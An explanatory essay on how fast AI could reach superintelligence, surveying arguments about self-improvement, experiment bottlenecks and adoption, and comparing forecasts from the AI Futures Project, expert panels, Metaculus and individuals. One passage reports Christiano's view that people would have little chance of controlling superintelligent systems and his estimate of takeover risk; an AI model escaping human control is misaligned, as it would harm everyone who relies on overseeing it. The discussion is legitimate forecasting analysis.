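In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects automated AI research to make so much progress in a single year that AI soon matches the best human experts in every field. One reason to believe him is that AI researchers largely work on learning methods, which carry over between subjects.

Suppose a model needs 10,000 past cases to learn to investigate insurance claims, and the typical insurer has kept 500. If AI researchers find a method that needs only 200, the typical insurer suddenly has more than enough, and the same method may well work for tax audits. People show that something like this is possible, since an investigator becomes an expert from the cases that fit into one career. (Evolution gave people a head start, so a machine might need more.)

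Developers can also run many copies of an AI. A person who investigates one claim every working day needs about forty years to investigate 10,000, but 10,000 copies of a model could do it in a day, and the developer could train the next version on all 10,000 investigations. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination between AI agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside self-improvement, new technical paradigms, and larger models trained on more data.

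Sometimes AI doesn't need outside data. Bensinger and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, which started out knowing nothing about the board game Go and learned by playing against itself. Within three days it was stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. They expect AI to pass quickly through the human level in other fields too, because computers have usually done so once people worked out how to automate a task.

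Today's models can't learn a job the way a new employee does. Patel grants in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that this limits their usefulness in real work, so his forecast depends on automated researchers solving that problem.

### Fields without a scoreboard

AlphaGo Zero could teach itself because the rules of Go determine who won each game. But a fraud investigator who accuses an honest customer may never learn of the mistake, and a lawyer may wait two years to learn whether a strategy worked. A model can invent practice cases in fraud investigation and law, but it also has to grade its answers, and it may grade its own misconceptions as correct.

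Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence do not imply one another. A self-improving system could make itself far faster and cheaper because a computer can measure speed and cost, but nobody has a clear test of creativity that the system could use to improve in the same way.

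Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI agents attempt the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, add that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or made-up data. When criticised, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of one budget unspent.

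But these are failures at AI research, so they are mainly a reason to doubt that a SAR will arrive soon. By definition a SAR has research taste, so it has already learned to make some judgements that nobody can score immediately. The sceptic then has to explain why it couldn't learn to make them in other fields. One answer is that AI research gives unusually quick feedback. A researcher can often test a hunch about a training method on a small model by the next morning, and a system could build up taste from millions of such results. Diplomacy doesn't offer this kind of feedback, because diplomats can't rerun a negotiation.

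Much of the data also doesn't exist yet or is out of developers' reach. Narayanan mentions the unwritten knowledge of doctors and lawyers. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson argues that neither a shortage of data nor AI that excels only in the lab would stop an intelligence explosion. Even if he is right, other fields could still lag, since AI can go on improving AI without knowing how to run a hospital.

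The slowest fields needn't delay TED-AI much if they are few. The AI Futures Project's test requires only 95% of remote jobs, which leaves some room for work with very slow feedback. The experience of human experts also puts an upper limit on how much an AI should need to match them. No such limit exists for superintelligence, because nobody has ever been that good at law or diplomacy, and no records show what that level of skill looks like.

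The best evidence would come from fields that developers haven't trained their models for. A quick step to superintelligence in every field looks more likely if each new model needs far fewer cases than the last to reach the level of a competent trainee, and less likely if models improve rapidly in mathematics and programming but barely at work without clear answers. Narayanan's team has found something like the second pattern in AI agents. Over about two years, the agents' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes giving the same result each time and detecting their own failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

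Such evidence could matter, at least to people who haven't made up their minds. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk from AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. The speakers mostly disagreed about what causes what and what will happen, and rarely about present facts.

### Unlimited thinking and one year of waiting

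An AI that matches or beats every expert would still have to act in the physical world. Cotra thinks that much of the disagreement about risk, even among people with short timelines, is about how quickly it could change that world. The first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on all the others if a six-month lead in AI put it centuries ahead in weapons, but it couldn't if AGI merely helped rich economies keep growing at 2% a year.

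Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. With unlimited thinking speed, it still takes a year. The speedup is tenfold at most, by the same arithmetic that applies when people have to do the last tenth of the research. If thinking becomes $s$ times as fast and the total wait becomes $e$ times as short, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{0.9/s + 0.1/e}$$

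| Thinking speed | Same experiments | Half the waiting | A tenth of the waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3x | 7.1x | 10x |
| 100 times | 9.2x | 17x | 53x |
| Unlimited | 10x | 20x | 100x |

The tenfold limit assumes that a faster thinker runs the same experiments, but a better thinker would choose different ones. Suppose one of 1,024 parts in a machine is faulty, and each test takes a day. Testing the parts one at a time would take about 500 days on average, but testing half of them together, then half of the group containing the fault, and so on, would take ten days.

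Choosing experiments well can't remove every wait. If a year-long project includes a six-month test of whether the finished product lasts that long, the project will still take at least six months, however well the other experiments are chosen. It can therefore go at most twice as fast.

Other projects involve far more waiting. Narayanan notes that testing a medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years and thousands of people. If a treatment takes three years to design and twelve to test, designing it instantly would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast.

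### The fast-takeoff dilemma

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns this into a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. Luuk, who works on machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. An agent's intelligence, $\beta$, is the chance that it deliberately picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random. If a share $r$ of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of testing a useful one is

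$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

The "regular" agent has a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the "superintelligent" one has 0.9. If every hypothesis is useful, both succeed every time and intelligence makes no difference. If hardly any are, the superintelligent agent succeeds up to nine times as often. The simulations gave these averages:

| Task | Tests by the regular agent | Tests by the superintelligent agent | Speedup |
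|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with most of the knowledge already in place | 22 | 12 | 1.8x |
| The same, plus three useless ideas for every real one | 98 | 13 | 7.5x |
| Physical research, starting from little knowledge | 88 | 10 | 8.9x |

Superintelligence adds little when the remaining tasks are easy, because the regular agent doesn't waste much time either. The speedup is large when the tasks are hard, but mostly because the regular agent has slowed down. The superintelligent agent still needs ten or more tests, and each physical test takes as long as growing the cells or building the prototype.

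How fast that is depends on how long each test takes. If each takes an hour, thirteen tests take just over half a day. Luuk accepts that progress in purely digital work could be this quick, so his dilemma doesn't rule out a fast takeoff in AI software. If each takes a month, the same tests take thirteen months, while the regular agent's 98 take about eight years. Luuk calls a takeoff fast only if it takes between minutes and a couple of weeks. But most people would also call this slower pace fast, since by Cotra's measure it would be more than seven years of progress in every calendar year.

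Luuk's numbers also depend on choices he made in the simulation. The ninefold limit is 0.9 divided by 0.1. When he compared the superintelligent agent with one whose $\beta$ was 0.009, the limit rose to a hundredfold, and the speedup on the second task rose from 7.5x to 21x. Nobody knows what values of $\beta$ would describe a chemist or a superintelligence, and Luuk says the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems.

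Each test in the simulation accepts or rejects a single hypothesis, so an agent can't test half the machine at once. Luuk replies that more informative experiments would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor, and that his limit already allows for this. That doesn't seem right, because his limit compares agents that all have to confirm useful hypotheses one by one. It can't show how much an agent would gain by confirming many together.

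The length of a test is also fixed, although Luuk accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster. For example, working out a protein's shape used to take months or years in a laboratory, and AI can now predict many shapes in minutes. But the AI learned from well over 100,000 shapes that people had measured over about half a century, which also supports Luuk's point that someone has to collect the data first.

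The simulation also doesn't allow tests to run in parallel. With enough laboratories, even the regular agent could test its bad ideas alongside its good ones and lose little time to them. Luuk rightly answers that more laboratories can't shorten a single long experiment, or a series in which each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a company runs ten-year trials of ten drugs at the same time, and one drug works. An AI that chose better candidates might get five successes from ten trials, but patients would still wait ten years for the first.

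So the dilemma is a good argument against expecting new drugs or materials within days of superintelligence, but a much weaker one against expecting decades of progress in a few years, because that progress could come from better instruments, better choices and more laboratories.

### AI as a normal technology

A treatment that has passed its trials still has to reach patients. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society through slow adoption. They objected to treating AI as something like a separate species.

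Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but think that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. They criticise those who mention clinical trials as if that ended the discussion. They would ask whether regulators could make trials faster, or whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. Their view is therefore less of a fixed prediction, since the pace of change depends partly on how well people deal with the obstacles.

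Narayanan told an AI conference in July that today's models are good enough to transform the economy, but that this will take a couple of decades because organisations have to fit AI into their systems, make it reliable and change the rules that forbid its use. In software, he estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. AI has not made the rest much faster, which includes finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result.

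A superintelligence might not have to wait for existing companies to adapt, because it could run new ones. Narayanan answers that letting AI own companies and hire and fire people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI had good goals. He wants governments to prevent it. That may be wise, but it means the slow timetable is partly a recommendation, and he says it isn't guaranteed.

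Narayanan also doubts that there is much room above human ability in many tasks. His example is weather forecasting. Weather is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a million times as accurate would extend a forecast by only about forty days, because a million is roughly twenty doublings. No intelligence could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this and that people are already close to the limit. But AI has recently produced better medium-range weather forecasts than the best conventional methods, so people hadn't reached the limit even in weather forecasting.

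Narayanan thinks that where there is room to improve, people are limited more by their learning and tools than by their biology. He hopes that people working with AI will stay ahead of AI working alone. In chess, AI alone overtook people working with AI, but chess has a clear measure of success, and the same may not happen in work that depends on knowing what a particular client wants.

On Cotra's slow view, rapid self-improvement has to wait for factories and robots, so industry should change visibly before AI can do all the intellectual work of science. If AI could do all that work while factories still looked much as they do today, that would count against this view.

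In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes what he calls responsible scepticism. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do. They doubt that AI will soon automate its own research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after.

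Williams is broadly sympathetic to these doubts but knows of no conclusive argument for them. He thinks the best of them concern only speed and scale. A sceptic may agree about where AI is heading but expect slower self-improvement, more uneven superintelligence and more gradual change.

One of his general reasons for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen, and this would be the largest and fastest transformation in history. That is a good reason to start with a low probability that the world will be transformed within a few years. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI will automate AI research, because there is now direct evidence of AI speeding that research up.

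## When do forecasters expect superintelligence, and how do they reach their dates?

Forecasters estimate when superintelligence might arrive by extending trends, modelling the feedback loop in AI research, surveying experts or pooling guesses on a website. Nearly all of them then adjust the result using their own judgement, and a few rely almost entirely on that judgement.

### Extending a trend

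To extrapolate, a forecaster picks a quantity that rises as AI improves, guesses its value at the milestone, and works out when the trend will reach that value. The crudest choice is revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would pass $100 trillion, which is most of the present world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters admit there is "something silly" about this method, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off. They still give it some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

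An older approach starts from the human brain. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the brain, and when people would have that much. Her median was 2050. Davidson added the speedup from AI doing AI research and got 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

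The AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate what AI systems can do. Its AI Futures Model originally used METR's time horizons to predict the Automated Coder (AC), but nobody knows how long a horizon that milestone needs. Kokotajlo's working figure was tasks that take a person three years, completed 80% of the time. In April 2026 he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, as he then assumed, that cut alone brings the milestone forward by

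$$4 \times \log_2 3 \approx 6 \text{ months}$$

The AI Futures Project lists it among several reasons why his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Twenty-one months to an Automated Coder

By August the group favoured a different trend, coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* tracks uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means that AI is no help at all. If uplift is now $U_0$, the milestone needs $U_{AC}$, and the extra speed doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

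$$D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo assumed that uplift is 2x now and will be 20x at the milestone, and that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in May 2028. If it doubles every 3.5 months, the wait is about 15 months.

The shorter doubling time comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled about every two months. But Anthropic's Mythos model was well ahead of the company's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

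Much of the uncertainty about when AI will replace software engineers comes from uncertainty about how much it helps them today. Anthropic's staff reported 4x in April, and starting there would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, from an earlier METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting there gives 44 months. The endpoint matters far less. It is 32x in the full model's median case, and using that figure instead of 20x adds less than four months.

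Kokotajlo's published median for AC in August was November 2027, earlier than the simple formula gives with his inputs. The full model lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more coding and speeds up research. He also took time horizons and revenue into account, and was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but acknowledge that they may still have leaned towards the dates they already believed.

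### From coding to superintelligence

Nobody has data from a takeoff, so forecasters have to model it. The AI Futures Model divides takeoff into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, automated coding speeds up experiments while AI's research taste improves, until the company developing it has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI does all the research, and progress towards superintelligence either speeds up or slows down.

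The outcome of the third stage depends mostly on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose the next doubling of ability needs twice as much research effort as the last one, and the company can run only as many experiments as before. If AI with better taste gets 2.5 times as much out of each experiment, the next doubling takes 80% as long as the last one. If it gets only 1.5 times as much, the doubling takes a third longer, so progress slows and the explosion dies out.

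Nobody knows the right inputs, so the forecasters run the model many times with different ones. In some runs superintelligence follows SAR within months, while in others the company has to wait for more chips. The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, the model gave a 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of AC. He raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and running the rest of the economy.

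Halstead adjusted the August results in the other direction, cutting the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60% because 70% seemed too confident. In a quarter of his simulations he also imposed a minimum of six months between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), to allow for delays nobody had thought of. Until that update, the model had left out one such delay, the time it takes to retrain an AI with better algorithms. Ord raises much the same problem about generation times. Including retraining time made very fast takeoffs less likely.

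The model is weakest on fields other than AI research. It tracks skill at AI research and converts this into general ability, and the AI Futures Project calls the conversion "very rough". People who expect a long gap between SAR and TED-AI dispute that conversion, so running the model more times won't persuade them.

### The November update

METR's report on Anthropic surprised the forecasters. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was already speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. The group had also judged in August that real-world progress was only 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas a 1.7x speedup would put it five months ahead of the scenario.

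On 10 November they published new dates for SAR, calculated in several ways:

- A straight-line extension of the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty about the inputs.
- Extending the growth in labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028.
- Anthropic has published figures for how much of its research AI does at various levels of independence, and extending those gives late 2027.
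- AI's uplift to research has been growing by a larger factor with each point on Epoch's capabilities index. Extending that pattern gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago.
- A toy model by Davidson has superintelligence arriving in about a year if software alone can sustain an explosion, which would put SAR in 2027.
- The AI Futures Model gives a median of February 2027 if the forecasters keep only the runs in which AI's speedup reached 1.7x in November.

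Some of these trends are steep. Patel reports that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. A trend measured over so few months could still speed up or slow down a lot.

The February date needs the most caution. If Kokotajlo's August model had run 10,000 times, fewer than 400 runs would have matched November. Keeping only those runs makes sense if the model was right about how research works and only its inputs were off, but less sense if the model itself was wrong or METR's estimate was too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. When they kept only the runs with a speedup of 1.2x in May as well as 1.7x in November, they got later dates, because progress in those runs had been accelerating less sharply.

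Their final forecast is that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Most of the six calculations give dates in the second half of 2027, but they aren't independent, because nearly all of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself. If extra computing power explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, several of the dates will move later together.

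### How a question's wording moves the date

Surveys draw on far more people than one forecasting group does. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report asking four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about the step from high human-level AI to superintelligence, which is the step that most concerns forecasters now. The experts expected it to take less than 30 years, which today would count as a very slow takeoff.

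Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey of AI researchers in 2023. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Respondents put the two events 69 years apart, even though jobs consist of tasks and a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job.

Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires employers to adopt the technology after it is invented. That could account for some of the gap, though Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. Perhaps respondents thought of software when asked about "every task" and of nurses and plumbers when asked about "every job". Quoting only one of these dates can give a misleading impression of how soon the same researchers expect full automation.

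Even when the definition is fixed, forecasters' dates depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some people how likely a milestone was by a given year, and others in which year it would reach a given probability. A consistent forecaster's answers to the two questions would match, but according to Sarma and colleagues, framing effects of this kind move the answer by ten to fifteen years. The AI Futures Project takes this as a sign that most of the experts had not thought much about the question.

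The newest large panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person.

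The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

People will naturally quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but the figure leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't come this century. Putting that back in gives roughly

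$$0.8 \times 25\% = 20\% \text{ by } 2039, \qquad 0.8 \times 50\% = 40\% \text{ by } 2050$$

The plain probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which is in the late 2050s if the dates in between are evenly spread. (Multiplying medians from separate questions is only approximate.)

An earlier question to the same panel caused more confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and who expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% while giving rapid progress almost no chance. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out. The AGI question is better because it asks for the probability that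 a majority will agree.

These answers also predate METR's report by about six months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts and superforecasters had recently expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

### Betting on a definition

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can forecast a date and revise it at any time. In late July 2026, the median forecast for the first "general AI" was 8 November 2030. For "weakly general AI", which has an easier set of tests, the median was 3 September 2027, from about 1,800 forecasters. Neither question is about superintelligence. To count as general, an AI must complete a robotics task as well as pass written tests, so a system that excelled at law and mathematics could still fail.

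Forecasts on a website can change much faster in response to news than survey results can. In about the third week of June, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 23 June 2028, and over the next five weeks or so it moved more than nine months earlier. Such a quick change is more useful if the forecasters had learned something important than if they were following one another. The July figures are also already old, since they predate METR's report by more than three months.

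The Metaculus date for general AI is twenty years earlier than the expert panel's median for AGI, partly because the definitions differ. The forecasters are also selected differently. The institute recruits its panel, while Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to answer questions about it.

### Individual forecasters after METR's report

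Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. In a conversation recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed outside data could improve itself enough to make something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave that a 10–20% chance over the next three years and said the evidence didn't justify more. According to Patel's summary, Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

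Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will be doing all AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate so much after that point that AI's weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data, would soon disappear.

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he also gives about a 20% chance of an explosion in the next two years. If an explosion would soon bring full automation, that leaves about 30 percentage points for the eleven years after that, so the yearly chance is highest in the first two years. Patel says the two men agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that civilisation needs a plan either way.

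Paul Christiano gives one of the highest probabilities of superintelligence within the coming year, about one in three if development continues on its present course without slowing down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thinks people would have very little chance of controlling such systems. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the same year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

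Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by 13 November he expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He calls this superintelligence, though by the AI Futures Project's definitions it is only TED-AI.

AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and two years later one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel argues that AI research should suit such systems even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, while AI companies will use a training method that works even if nobody knows why. He cites a friend's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier, because the main ideas were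 already available. A tireless system that knew every neighbouring field might have combined them sooner.

The transformer example is weaker than it looks. A researcher in 2015 would have had thousands of other combinations of ideas to try, each requiring computing power, and the right one is easy to see only in hindsight. Patel's broader comparison is stronger because a training method has a measurable result, but the comparison supports a forecast about SAR much better than one about experts in every field.

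Tadepalli thinks people are changing their forecasts too quickly. He doesn't think superintelligence, in which he too includes TED-AI, is likely in 2027. His objections to METR's evidence about AI's contribution are relevant to when SAR will arrive, while his doubts about fields other than AI research would apply even if SAR came next year. Mowshowitz is closer to the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nobody had anything close to SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, when the AI companies first described their own pace.

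| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Probability or median | Date made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | 10 November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | 10 November 2026 |
| Patel | AI matching the best experts in every field | None stated | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | 13 November 2026 |
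| Christiano, speaking to Patel | Superintelligence | Development doesn't slow | About 1 in 3 within a year | 16 November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | None stated | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | 18 November 2026 |
| Tadepalli | TED-AI | None stated | Not likely in 2027 | 22 November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, speaking to Patel | Explosion yielding AI better than any expert | None stated | Over 50% before 2029 | 27 November 2026 |
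| Erdil, speaking to Patel | Explosion yielding AI better than any expert | None stated | About 20% before 2029 | 27 November 2026 |
| Erdil, speaking to Patel | Full automation | None stated | Median 2040 | 27 November 2026 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including a robotics test | None stated | Median November 2030 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 |

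Some of these forecasts are compatible even though they sound opposed. Tadepalli's forecast is only about 2027, so it doesn't conflict with Patel's "by 2030". Erdil and the expert panel do disagree, although their medians are only ten years apart. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that AI will be better than any expert before 2029, while the panel's median answers imply that a less demanding milestone won't reach the same chance until 2039.

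### What a slowdown would do to the dates

Governments or companies may well slow AI development, which could delay superintelligence. In December 2026, a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or imposed by the US government, would delay TED-AI by at least a year (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*). The panel also considered delays as short as a month. Oscar combined the panel's answers with the AI Futures Project's dates and found that the median date for TED-AI became seven to nine months later.

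A fairly small chance of delay can move a median that far. In the earlier example, a possible slowdown cut the chance of TED-AI before 2028 from 50% to 35%. If each further month adds two percentage points, the chance gets back to 50% after seven and a half months, so the median moves later by that much.

Oscar's calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI is one year away or ten. But alarming progress could make a slowdown more likely, and a very fast takeoff could leave too little time to agree on one.

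## How accurate have past forecasts of AI progress been?

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that the human population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They had gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found a curve that matched them with a typical error of about 7%:

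$$N = \frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The forecast was not about AI, but its curve comes from the same equation that modellers now use for an intelligence explosion, with $p$ at about 2. It is one of the few singularity forecasts whose date has passed.

### Why the population curve failed

Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed instead that people who can communicate work together to overcome shortages, so a larger population grows faster. Their model worked well for decades. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who says the projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population in 1994 was larger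 than the model projected.

But the curve depends on the growth rate continuing to rise, and the actual rate peaked in 1963, at over 2% a year, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. (Figures from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy put the peak in 1968.) By 2020 the rate was below 1%, while the curve required about 14%. Anyone who compared only the total population with the forecast would have kept judging it a success for some thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

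Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist whom Gibbs interviewed, says von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Biology would have stopped the curve anyway, because a year before the singularity the population would have to double in six months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes.

The exact day was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that he didn't really believe the population would become infinite. But he and his colleagues also calculated that Napoleon, with the data of his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and that they could predict it to within about ten. The calculation assumed that population would keep following the same curve, so more data only gave a more precise date for something that was never going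 to happen.

### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is easier to learn from because it included many numerical predictions that people could check within months. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated how fast each quantity had progressed relative to the prediction, and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

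The grades for individual predictions varied a lot. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion around October 2025 instead of June. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Progress on METR's time horizons was either 1.04x or 0.66x the predicted pace, depending on whether the comparison used a typical run of the forecasting model or the published graph, which contained an error.

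The result also depended on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging them. Without the grouping, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%, though they considered this a worse measure.

A pace can also serve as a forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events take

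$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51 \text{ months}$$

and so run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its grade to roughly 70–90%. AI revenue and abilities had grown quickly, but the group had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so some of the increase may have come from no longer counting early misses. The scenario's account of early 2026, in which coding automation takes off, was close to what happened. Its account of mid-2026 was further off, because China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as predicted.

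Then in November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This doesn't contradict the August grade, because they measure different things. The grades of 65% and 70–90% compare how far benchmarks, revenue and other quantities have moved since April 2025 with how far the scenario predicted they would. The November estimate measures how much AI is speeding up progress now.

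A world that moved at 80% of the scenario's pace for nineteen months would have covered about fifteen months of its events and be nearly four months behind. Its researchers could still be getting as much help from AI as researchers get in the scenario five months later. If so, the world would soon start to catch up.

The source of the estimates also changed. In February, AI's speedup of research was among the quantities behind forecast, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. In November, they relied on METR's investigation at Anthropic. Part of the move from behind forecast to ahead of it may come from replacing one uncertain estimate with another.

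The writer Ramez Naam thinks the progress in *AI 2027* is still far too fast for the work that matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the lengths of tasks that AI can complete in the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are also too long, by factors of 33 and 41 respectively.

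If task lengths double every four months, a factor of 111 means the world is more than two years behind the scenario. Data from real work is an imperfect test, because staff choose which jobs to give an AI and may choose short ones they can check. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which is hard to reconcile with everyday work simply being a few months behind the benchmarks.

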